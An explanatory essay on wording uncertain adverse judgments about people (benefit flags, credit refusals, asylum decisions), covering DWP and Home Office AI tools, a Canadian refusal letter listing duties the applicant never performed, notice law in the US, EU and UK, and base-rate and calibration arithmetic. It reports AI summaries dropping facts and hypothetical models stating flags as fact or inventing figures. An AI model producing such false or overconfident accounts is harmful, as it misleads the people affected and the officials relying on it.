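# How AI systems should phrase uncertain adverse judgments about individuals

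## What these messages are and who writes them

An adverse judgment is a statement or decision that counts against a person, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Benefits agencies, insurers, landlords and immigration departments make such judgments every day and have to tell people about them, usually in writing. They increasingly use AI to select cases, summarise files or write the messages. The judgment is often uncertain, so whoever writes the message must decide how much of that uncertainty to show the recipient, who may be about to lose an income or the right to stay in a country.

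Adverse judgments differ in how much they settle. A *flag* signals that a case deserves a closer look, before anyone has reached a conclusion. For example, a bank may text a customer to ask whether they really made a purchase abroad. A *risk score* is a number that expresses how likely an unwanted event is, and lenders use credit scores to gauge whether an applicant will repay. Organisations often turn scores into flags by choosing a cut-off and reviewing everything above it. A *determination* has legal or practical effect, as when a council refuses a parking permit and the applicant has to park elsewhere.

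A *notice* is a formal message in which the deciding body tells a person about a proposed or completed decision, the grounds for it and how to contest it. A parking ticket, for example, is a notice that gives the time, place, alleged offence and address for appeals. *Recourse* is whatever the recipient can then do about the judgment. The motorist can send in a parking receipt. In other cases, a person might correct a record, ask for a review, appeal, or change their circumstances and apply again.

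In practice, a flag can have the same effect as a determination. *Risky business*, Stevens's article for welfare-rights advisers, describes claimants whose benefit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suspended for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk. One member of parliament reported hearing from 29 constituents with suspended payments. The article is some years old and is no guide to present practice, but it still shows how a flag can leave someone with no money coming in before the agency has decided anything.

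### Three jobs for a language model

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. It can be used in an adverse judgment in three ways, which differ mainly in what information the model has about the case.

An AI system can draft a letter that an official signs. The official decides, and the model works from whatever the official or the office software supplies, which may be the whole file or only the outcome and a few notes. The model has no access to considerations that influenced the official but were not recorded. It can still write a fluent paragraph of reasons from thin notes, and then the only safeguard is the official's reading of the draft. Software that helps officials prepare reasons is not new. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes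 a tool that Canadian officers use to review applications, organise files and prepare reasons in high-volume work.

A model can also deliver the decision itself, in a chat window or over the phone. It has the rules it must apply, the deciding body's connected records and, unlike the writer of a letter, the person's replies. A claimant can add a fact to the case during the conversation, for example by typing that last month's extra wages were a one-off bonus. But no official reads the message first, so any wording mistake reaches the recipient. Canada's immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, or IRCC) uses chatbots for client service but leaves final decisions, particularly refusals, to trained officers, according to New Canadian Media's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*.

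The remaining job is to explain a judgment that another system made. Typically a statistical model has scored the case, and the language model puts the result into words or answers the recipient's questions about it. The language model receives a score, a label such as "high risk", and sometimes a list of the factors that raised the score. Without that list, it cannot find out why the score was high. It can produce a likely reason from the file, but the recipient cannot tell that reason from the real one.

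### Systems in use in 2026

The DWP pays Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In 2022 it set up Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether claims are correct, and by the end of the 2024–25 financial year it had reviewed more than a million claims (DWP, *Targeted Case Review Management Information*, 2025). Millions more claimants can expect a review in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), a study that draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through one.

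In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says the model does nothing beyond this and staff make all the decisions. Researchers told IBTimes UK that the selection might disadvantage some claimants.

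Selection for a review only flags a claim for checking. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains to advisers that the reviews look for claims at risk of being incorrect, which includes overpayment, underpayment and possible fraud. A message that opened with the word "fraud" would therefore misdescribe what the department knows, and it would wrongly suggest to some underpaid claimants that they had received too much.

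A member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals the department had upheld. The answer, given on 22 October 2026 in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the test reported four weeks later, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But the word "directly" leaves open the possibility that a claim passes from the model to a reviewer and then to an investigator. A claimant investigated this way would have good reason to want to know how the process began.

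An older DWP model is more directly involved in refusals. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the tool, describes a classifier (a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones) that assesses the risk of each request before any money is paid. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) found that the department launched the model in 2021 and was still using it five years later. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP said the model had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years that staff then reviewed and rejected. A person therefore makes the decision here too, but the figure covers only refusals, so it doesn't show how many flagged requests were sound or how much the "high risk" label influenced the staff who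 reviewed them.

These two DWP tools produce uncertain judgments that a person or another program must then put into words. Neither tool is a language model, and neither writes to claimants.

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two language-model tools in asylum cases, which it describes in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the government's information about the country the applicant has left. Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the search tool went to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summarising tool from April 2026. Both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

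Ministers insist that neither tool decides anything. In an answer of 28 April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris described the summarising tool as an aid to casework that decision-makers cannot use to decide a claim. That is probably true in the sense that a caseworker makes the decision. But both tools generate new text, as Open Rights Group points out, and that text can omit or reframe an important fact. If a summary omits an arrest, the caseworker might refuse the claim because they see no sign of persecution. The refusal letter would then accurately describe the caseworker's reasoning but be badly wrong about the applicant.

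It is hard to say how often the summaries are wrong. In the Home Office's pilot, evaluators removed 9% of them as too inaccurate or incomplete to keep. Technical specialists had reviewed every summary in that pilot for accuracy, according to an answer under Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* heading. In live use, specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, Open Rights Group found from ministers' replies and freedom-of-information responses. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that of 203 summaries the Home Office checked, 45 (about 22%) failed. The Home Office has not published the marking form, so outsiders cannot tell whether a typical failure is a wrong date or a missing account of torture.

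Applicants cannot easily catch these mistakes. Illingworth notes that they are allowed to correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary and nobody tells them that AI produced it. The inspector who monitors the Home Office's border and immigration work has asked for more information about the tools while planning next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

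The Canadian case is the closest to a drafting failure. According to a newspaper column by Powell (2026), IRCC refused permanent residence in February 2026 to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing doing post-doctoral research at McMaster University. IRCC's reason was that her job duties did not match the work experience she had claimed. The duties listed in the letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026). She had never done this work or claimed it in her application.

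A disclaimer at the foot of the letter stated that an officer had verified all generated content and that the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which relays the Toronto Star's reporting. IRCC responded to the publicity by saying that a human officer had made the decision. Adé's lawyer believes that the software "hallucinated" (made up) the job duties. That is a natural reading, but these accounts do not establish it, and an officer might have copied the details from another applicant's file. The department reopened the case at the lawyer's request.

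Either way, the disclaimer was of little use to her. Canadian policy restricts AI's role in the decision itself. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published at about the time of the refusal, lists summarizing and producing documents among everyday uses of AI, but rules out tools that refuse applications or recommend refusal. An earlier IRCC briefing note, *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS*, was stricter and barred any use of generative AI to support decisions on applications. A restriction that covers only the decision does not protect applicants from false statements in the grounds, which is where Adé's letter was wrong.

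The letter's specificity did help. Because it listed the supposed duties, she could see at once that they were not hers, and her lawyer had something definite to dispute. If the department had written only that her experience was insufficient, the mistake might never have been found.

### An invented case

The following case is invented and deliberately ordinary. A person claims a benefit that falls as earnings rise, and declares their wages to the agency every month. A statistical model flags the claim because it resembles claims on which the agency overpaid in the past. The agency later obtains a payroll record showing wages £200 a month higher than the claimant declared.

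At the time of the flag, the agency knows only that this claim looks like some others, and it has no evidence of an error in this one. The payroll record is a different kind of evidence because it concerns this claimant and a particular sum, but it doesn't show why the figures differ. The employer may have entered the pay wrongly, or the record may belong to somebody else with a similar name. The claimant may have declared take-home pay where the form asked for pay before tax, or may have hidden the money on purpose. The £200 is the gap between two wage figures, not the amount overpaid, and its effect on the benefit depends on the scheme's rules.

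Suppose the agency asks a language model for a letter. Working from the flag alone, the language model might write, "We have overpaid you because you did not report all your earnings." The sentence is clear, but nobody at the agency has grounds to believe it. If the agency sent it to everyone whose claim the statistical model flags, it would accuse some people who had reported all their earnings. Automated systems in Michigan and Australia made similar errors in the 2010s, accusing many thousands of people of fraud and demanding payment of debts they did not owe.

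Softening the wording can make a message less accusatory, but it can also leave out information the claimant needs. Suppose the payroll record has arrived and the agency has already cut the monthly payment. A cautious model might write, "There may be a difference in some of the information we hold, and we are looking into your claim." This doesn't accuse the claimant of anything, but it conceals the agency's decision. A claimant who takes it for a routine update may miss the deadline to appeal.

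## What the law requires the message to say

Court rulings, benefit rules, lending law and data protection law each set out part of what a deciding body must tell the recipient of an adverse judgment. No single law lists everything, and the duties differ by country and by kind of decision.

In the United States, the starting point for public benefits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a ruling on welfare payments in New York. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, add more detailed lists of what a notice must say. eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* covers Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. eCFR's *Notice of adverse action* covers SNAP, which helps poor households buy food. Lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB),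 a federal regulator, publishes Regulation B's notice rule as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, part of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who acts against a person because of a consumer report, such as a credit file.

In Europe, the main sources are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its British descendant the UK GDPR, and the EU's AI Act.

| What the recipient must be able to learn | Where the duty comes from |
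|---|---|
| The action | Medicaid rules, SNAP rules, Regulation B |
| The date it takes effect | Medicaid rules |
| The reasons | *Goldberg*, Medicaid rules, SNAP rules, Regulation B |
| The regulation or change in law behind the action | Medicaid rules |
| The evidence relied on | *Goldberg*, for the decision after a hearing |
| Any credit score used, who supplied the report, and the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
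| The right to a hearing, and whether benefits continue in the meantime | Medicaid rules, SNAP rules |
| Whether the recipient may have to repay those benefits | SNAP rules |
| A telephone number and any free legal help | SNAP rules |
| The ban on discrimination in lending and the agency that enforces it | Regulation B |
| That an automated system made a significant decision | UK GDPR, Article 22C |
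| How an automated system used the person's data, on request | GDPR, Article 15 |
| The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | AI Act, Article 86 |

No recipient is entitled to every item on the list. For example, a lender does not have to mention free legal help, and a Medicaid agency has no credit score to disclose.

### Notices about public benefits

*Goldberg* began with 20 New Yorkers whose welfare payments officials had stopped or were about to stop. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. The case never settled who was right, but he could dispute the reason because he knew what it was.

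The U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must offer recipients an in-person hearing before it stops their welfare. It must first give them "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons for a proposed termination". After the hearing, the official who decides should state the reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full legal opinion.

New York City lost *Goldberg* because of its hearings. The Court found nothing wrong with the content of the city's notices, which combined a letter with a conversation with a caseworker. Through these, officials told recipients which questions about their eligibility were still open and, apparently, "the legal and factual bases for the Department's doubts". An agency can therefore write that it has a question about someone's earnings and still comply with *Goldberg*, as long as it explains the question and what it proposes to do.

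Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to require a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a situation calls for. Courts must consider the private interest at stake, and the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure along with the probable value of extra safeguards. They weigh these against the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguards.

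In the invented benefits case, the private interest is the claimant's monthly income. The risk of error depends on how often payroll records are wrong or belong to somebody else. A call to the employer would catch some of those mistakes but would take staff time. American courts therefore consider the probability of error when deciding how much procedure the agency must provide, but neither ruling requires the agency to tell the claimant that probability.

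The Medicaid rules are more specific about the letter, which must state the intended action and its date, "a clear statement of the specific reasons", the legal basis, the right to a hearing and when coverage continues during an appeal. The agency must normally send it at least ten days before acting. Beneficiaries who ask for a hearing before the action takes effect usually keep their services until the decision, although the agency may recover the cost if they lose.

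The time limit for requesting a hearing is separate and can be as long as 90 days after the notice is mailed. Someone who appeals on day 40 may be in time for a hearing but too late to keep their treatment going. A patient whose letter gives only the later deadline could therefore lose their care.

One Medicaid rule does use the language of probability. An agency may shorten the ten-day notice period to five days if it has facts indicating "probable fraud" and has verified them, if possible, through secondary sources. The phrase affects only the timing, and the rule does not require the agency to include it in the letter. A language model that copied it there from the case file would be adding a legally unnecessary accusation.

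SNAP notices must use "easily understandable language" and give a telephone number and, if possible, the name of someone to contact. They must also warn that a household may have to repay benefits it receives during an unsuccessful appeal. Households need this information to decide whether to keep receiving benefits while they appeal.

The SNAP rules also provide for notices that combine a proposed cut with a request to verify information from a computer match, such as a payroll record that disagrees with declared wages. The agency can therefore use one letter to describe the discrepancy, ask about it and warn of the cut.

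### Reasons for refusing credit

A lender generally must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B requires these to be the principal reasons. A lender cannot write only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score, since neither gives the applicant anything to check.

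The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, says a reason must be a factor that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if it seems odd. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

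Many lenders combine a scoring system with human judgment, and the reasons they give for a refusal must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the automated score but an employee refuses the loan, the reasons must be the ones the employee considered. If the score falls in a grey band and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. A language model that writes the letter therefore needs to be given the stage at which the refusal happened, since the application file alone may not include it.

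When an application is missing information, Regulation B also lets the lender write to the applicant, specifying what it needs, setting a reasonable deadline and explaining that it will not consider the application further without a reply. But if the lender already had enough information to decide and refused on other grounds, it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the decision draws on a consumer report. The message must tell the recipient which agency supplied the report and that the agency did not make the decision. The recipient has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. If the decision-maker used a credit score, it must disclose the score. These duties apply to landlords, insurers and employers as well as banks. The Act's duties do not replace Regulation B, so a lender that lists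 the factors behind a credit score must still give its own reasons for the refusal.

Machine learning makes these rules harder to follow, because a lender may not know why its model scored someone badly. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote adds that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation.

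CFPB (2024), a second circular first released in September 2023, bars lenders from ticking the nearest item in the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample refusal form if it doesn't accurately state why they refused someone. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender thought the two were related. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender might need to tell the customer the type of shop or what they had bought.

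The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) counts them among 67 documents withdrawn that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in litigation. The withdrawal notice, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but instructed the bureau not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

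The duty to give specific reasons is still in Regulation B. The circulars interpreted that regulation, and the second one stated that such documents impose no legal requirements on lenders. The warning against ticking the nearest reason also comes from Regulation B's own commentary.

The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, which concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes. None removes the duty to give reasons. The bureau is no longer publicly committed to the strict reading, but a court could still interpret the text that way.

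A credit refusal also handles uncertainty differently from a benefits notice. The lender's prediction that the applicant might not repay is uncertain, but the letter need not mention it. The letter gives the inputs to that prediction, such as missed payments, which the applicant can check. In the invented benefits case, the reason for the decision is itself uncertain, because it is the claim that the claimant earned more than they declared. A benefits notice written in the style of a credit refusal would state that claim as fact.

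### Explanations under European law

GDPR Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

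These rights can also apply when one company scores a person and another uses the score to make a decision. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, since the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency would not have to explain it.

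The ruling concerned credit scores, but the same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose staff nearly always follow a "high risk" label.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result.

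An algorithm or mathematical formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The explanation is meant to let the person check and contest the decision, and most people cannot do this with a formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a refused customer might learn that they would have received the contract if one debt had not been on record. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

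Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk AI system in areas such as public benefits, credit, employment and asylum. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

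It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the date at 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above. The proposal would postpone the parts of Chapter III that define these systems and set the duties of those who build and use them, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The right to an explanation would then apply from August 2026, before the definition of the systems it covers was in force. An organisation that wants to rely on the later date should check the current version of Article 113, which sets out when each part of the Act applies.

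### Automated decisions and inferences in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article prohibited significant, solely automated decisions, with a few exceptions. The new articles generally allow them with safeguards, but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The article does not specify what the information must include.

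These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so they do not cover many of the messages that AI systems now help write. Article 22C does not apply to an asylum refusal if a caseworker weighs the claim and then signs a letter that a model drafted, but it may apply if the caseworker merely approves whatever the system recommends. The recipient usually cannot tell which happened.

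The most useful British rule on uncertainty comes from the principle that personal data must be accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, accepts in its guidance on AI and data protection that an AI system need not always be right. Many of its outputs are statistically informed guesses about a person. The regulator advises organisations to make clear in their records that these outputs are guesses, not facts, and to record where the data came from and which system made the inference.

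The advice is about records, but letters are based on them. In the invented case, suppose the statistical model's flag goes into the file as "undeclared earnings: yes". A language model drafting the letter cannot tell that this was a guess, and will probably write that the claimant failed to declare earnings. If the entry reads "claim resembles past overpaid claims; no evidence of error yet", the language model can write something true.

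### What the laws leave open

Suppose the agency has the payroll record and writes, "From 1 June we will reduce your payment because you earn £200 a month more than you declared. You can ask for a hearing." If the letter also gave the legal basis, contact details and rules on continued payments, it could satisfy the American lists for benefits notices, even though it states the extra earnings as fact when the agency knows only that a payroll record shows them.

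The agency could easily write "because a payroll record shows £200 a month more than you declared", which is just as clear and tells the claimant what to check. Arguably, a statement of "specific reasons" already has to mention the record, because the record is all the agency has. The agency could reply that the higher earnings are the reason and the record is only evidence for them. The regulations do not settle the point.

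These legal requirements are even less help with probabilities. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires disclosure of the credit score, but someone who learns that their score is 580 cannot work out from it how likely the lender is to be wrong about them. The European rulings require an explanation of how a system used someone's data, which need not show how often the system makes mistakes. A company could explain every important factor in a score without revealing that the score is a poor predictor.

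There is a reasonable case for not requiring a percentage. Many agencies have never measured how often their judgments are wrong, and a legal duty to print a percentage might lead them to print an unreliable one. A language model asked for a figure would readily supply one, even without data to support it. But the lack of a required number does not justify false certainty, and an agency can describe its evidence without calculating anything.

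### Whether more procedure makes decisions more accurate

Some critics doubt that notices and hearings are worth the cost. Justice Hugo Black objected in his *Goldberg* dissent that the government would have to keep paying people who were not entitled to benefits and could rarely recover the money. The majority accepted that hearings would cost more but thought agencies could limit the expense by holding them promptly and using staff well.

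The modern version of the argument concerns accuracy as well as money. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, criticise rules that impose the same procedures on almost any government use of AI. They accept that strong safeguards may suit a system like Michigan's, whose false fraud accusations led to the Cahoo litigation. But software that checks whether a form is blank poses little danger. If many people could opt out of it, the agency would have to run two systems, and everyone might wait longer.

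Martin and colleagues also point out that the human alternative is often poor. Nearly half of the refusals of SNAP benefits in 2022 involved an incorrect human decision or a failure to give proper notice. When unemployment claims rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, the share of benefits paid on time fell from 97% to below 60%. They think extra procedures can look responsible but do little about the technical and institutional causes of harm. They would rather agencies test systems in pilots, monitor them, and regularly check a random sample of outputs for errors.

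The SNAP figure supports their argument in one respect. Agencies were still breaking the notice rule, which dates from 1978, so a legal duty does not by itself ensure good letters. But the figure combines wrong decisions with defective notices, so it cannot show whether better notices would have led to fewer wrong decisions.

Recipients know things that the agency does not. In *Goldberg*, the Court endorsed the lower court's view that the risk of "honest error or irritable misjudgment" was too great to stop someone's welfare without letting them answer the case against them. The claimant in the invented case may recognise immediately that the payroll record belongs to a cousin with a similar name. An auditor who compared the letter with the file would miss the error because the two match. Kémy Adé caught the wrong job duties in her Canadian refusal letter because she knew what her job involved.

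This only works for people who respond, and silence is weak evidence that a decision was right. New York's officials argued for postponing hearings partly because most recipients accepted the end of their benefits without a challenge. But the Court observed that people who have lost their income must concentrate on finding the means to live, which leaves them less able to fight the agency. An agency that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of its mistakes, and the poorest recipients would probably suffer most of them.

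The objection is strongest against expensive procedures applied to every use of AI. It is much weaker against an accurate sentence about the reasons, which costs little to write once the agency has recorded them properly. The sampling that Martin and colleagues recommend would also help with the letters. By checking a random selection of flagged cases, an agency could learn how often its flags are wrong, which it must know before it can honestly tell a recipient how sure it is.

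## Working out how sure the system may be

A statistical model's score usually runs from 0 to 1, so it looks like a probability, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of anything. The agency can find out how reliable its scores and flags are only by comparing them with what reviewers later find. In the invented benefits case, this comparison shows much weaker evidence against the claimant than a claimant or an official might expect.

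### What a flag is worth

Suppose the agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 contain an overpayment. (The agency and these figures are invented.) The *base rate*, the share of all examined claims that contain an overpayment, is then 2%. The statistical model flags 1,600 of the overpaid claims and 4,900 of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
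| Not overpaid | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The model finds 80% of the overpayments and wrongly flags 5% of the other claims. Of the 6,500 claims it flags, 1,600 contain an overpayment, or about 1 in 4. This share, the *positive predictive value*, is the figure that matters to a flagged claimant.

The two figures are easy to confuse. An official who reads that the tool "detects 80% of overpayments" may conclude that a flagged claimant has probably been overpaid, when the chance is only one in four. A language model that drafts letters from the same product description could make the same mistake.

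The chance of fraud is much lower still. If one overpayment in ten is deliberate, and the model flags deliberate and honest overpayments at the same rate, then 160 of the 6,500 flagged claims, or about 1 in 40, involve fraud.

The positive predictive value depends on the base rate and on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the tool is to flag a true case than a false one. In the invented case the ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies the standard formula to the tools that American courts use to judge whether defendants awaiting trial will be violent:

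positive predictive value = 1 / (1 + (1 − base rate) / (base rate × likelihood ratio))

At a base rate of 2%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 49 to be right half the time and 147 to be right three-quarters of the time. Pollanen estimates that existing pretrial tools have ratios between about 2 and 6. A benefits model might do better, but the ratio of 16 assumed for the invented agency is generous by comparison. With a ratio of 4, the agency's flags would be right only about 1 time in 13.

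To fill in the table, the agency has to check a random sample of all its claims. If it reviewed only the flagged ones, it would not find the 400 overpayments the model missed or know the base rate.

### Adding the payroll record

The agency now obtains the payroll record, which shows higher wages than the claimant declared. Suppose such records turn up for 45% of flagged claims with an overpayment and 5% of flagged claims without one. Then 720 overpaid claimants and 245 others have such a record, so about 3 in 4 of these 965 people have been overpaid.

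The same calculation is quicker in odds. The flag alone gives odds of 1,600 to 4,900. Multiplying the first number by nine, the ratio of 45% to 5%, gives 14,400 to 4,900, or roughly 3 to 1. This is Bayes' rule. Only the ratio matters, so 9% and 1% would give the same answer.

The agency has to measure that ratio among flagged claims. If the statistical model already used payroll data, most flagged claims would show a mismatch whether or not they contained an overpayment, so the record would add little evidence. An agency that multiplied by a ratio taken from all claims would then count the same evidence twice.

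The chance of an overpayment also depends heavily on how common overpayments are among similar claims. If the same kind of record turned up on an unflagged claim, and was again nine times as common among overpaid claims, the chance would be only about 1 in 27, because unflagged claims are so rarely overpaid.

Even with both the flag and the record, the chance of fraud is about 1 in 13, assuming one overpayment in ten is still deliberate.

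### Checking scores against outcomes

So far the calculation has treated every flagged claim alike. Most models also give each claim its own score, and an agency may be tempted to print the score as a percentage. It can do so honestly only if the scores have good *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities agree with frequencies. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, define a score as calibrated over a population if, for every value *r* that occurs,

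P(Y = 1 | score = *r*) = *r*

Y = 1 means that what the system is looking for is present. Of the claims that score 0.3, for example, 30% should contain an overpayment.

Few claims share exactly the same score, so in practice analysts sort them into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of true cases. The agency's 6,500 flagged claims might look like this:

| Average score in the bin | Claims | Overpaid | Actual share overpaid |
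|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3,500 | 525 | 15% |
| 0.60 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 475 | 47.5% |

These scores put the claims in the right order but are far too high. More than half the claimants with a score around 0.80 have not been overpaid. The usual summary measure is the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of claims. Zero is perfect, and these scores have an error of 0.28.

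Such errors are common and often easy to correct. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a small open language model, adapted to medical notes, to estimate which hospital patients would die during their stay. The model ranked patients very well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the patient who died a higher score about 93% of the time. But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of patients died. After the researchers adjusted the scores using 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes, the calibration error fell from 0.286 to 0.007.

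*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) also found that simple rescaling repaired most miscalibration in small decision models, in one case reducing the error from 0.189 to 0.037. But one popular method made another model's calibration worse, so the agency should test any adjustment on cases it didn't use to develop that adjustment. The agency would probably also need more than 200 claims, since a random 200 would contain only about four overpayments.

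A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Cruz and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the average is calibrated by definition. The invented agency could assign a 2% risk to all 100,000 claims and be perfectly calibrated while learning nothing about any of them. Recalibration does not improve the flags either. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio the same at every corresponding cut-off, so the agency would have better-calibrated probabilities but make the same mistakes.

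### Errors that an average can hide

A score can be right on average but badly wrong for one group. Suppose 1,300 of the 6,500 flagged claimants work irregular hours, and the model counts their changing wages as a sign of overpayment. Only 130 of them (10%) have been overpaid, compared with 1,470 of the other 5,200 (28%). The total is still 1,600, so "about 1 in 4" is correct for flagged claimants as a whole. But it is more than double the true rate for people with irregular hours, and a check of the overall average would not reveal this.

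The remedy is to repeat the bin check within each group. The share of true cases at score *r* should be *r* both for irregular workers and for everyone else. This takes more data. If the agency checked 50 flagged irregular workers, it would expect to find about five overpayments, too few to reliably tell a rate of 10% from one of 20%.

Cruz and colleagues ran such a check on language models that predicted from census records whether Americans earned more than $50,000. The worst result came from a chat version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, which on average gave Black people scores 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. Most of the other models had no gap that large, and a few were biased in the opposite direction, so an agency cannot know the direction of the error without measuring it.

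Groups can also differ in how much the authorities know about them. Many risk tools count entries in official records, such as past arrests. Pollanen uses a simplified model to show that if police record more entries for innocent people in one group, flags will be right less often for that group, even if both groups offend at the same rate. The effect is smaller if guilty people in the heavily policed group also have more entries. A benefits agency that has repeatedly queried claims from one neighbourhood could create the same problem.

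Checking calibration by group still fails if the agency has recorded the wrong outcome. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. It appeared well calibrated for costs among both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A benefits agency would make a similar mistake if it trained a model to predict which claims staff would refer to investigators and then described the result as the risk of fraud.

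Earlier interventions can also distort the outcome data. Suppose a call from staff prompts a flagged claimant to correct the wages in time to prevent an overpayment. The records will show no overpayment, so a model trained on them may learn that such claims are safe. One remedy is to train only on claims where nobody intervened, provided that the recorded facts account for why staff left those claims alone.

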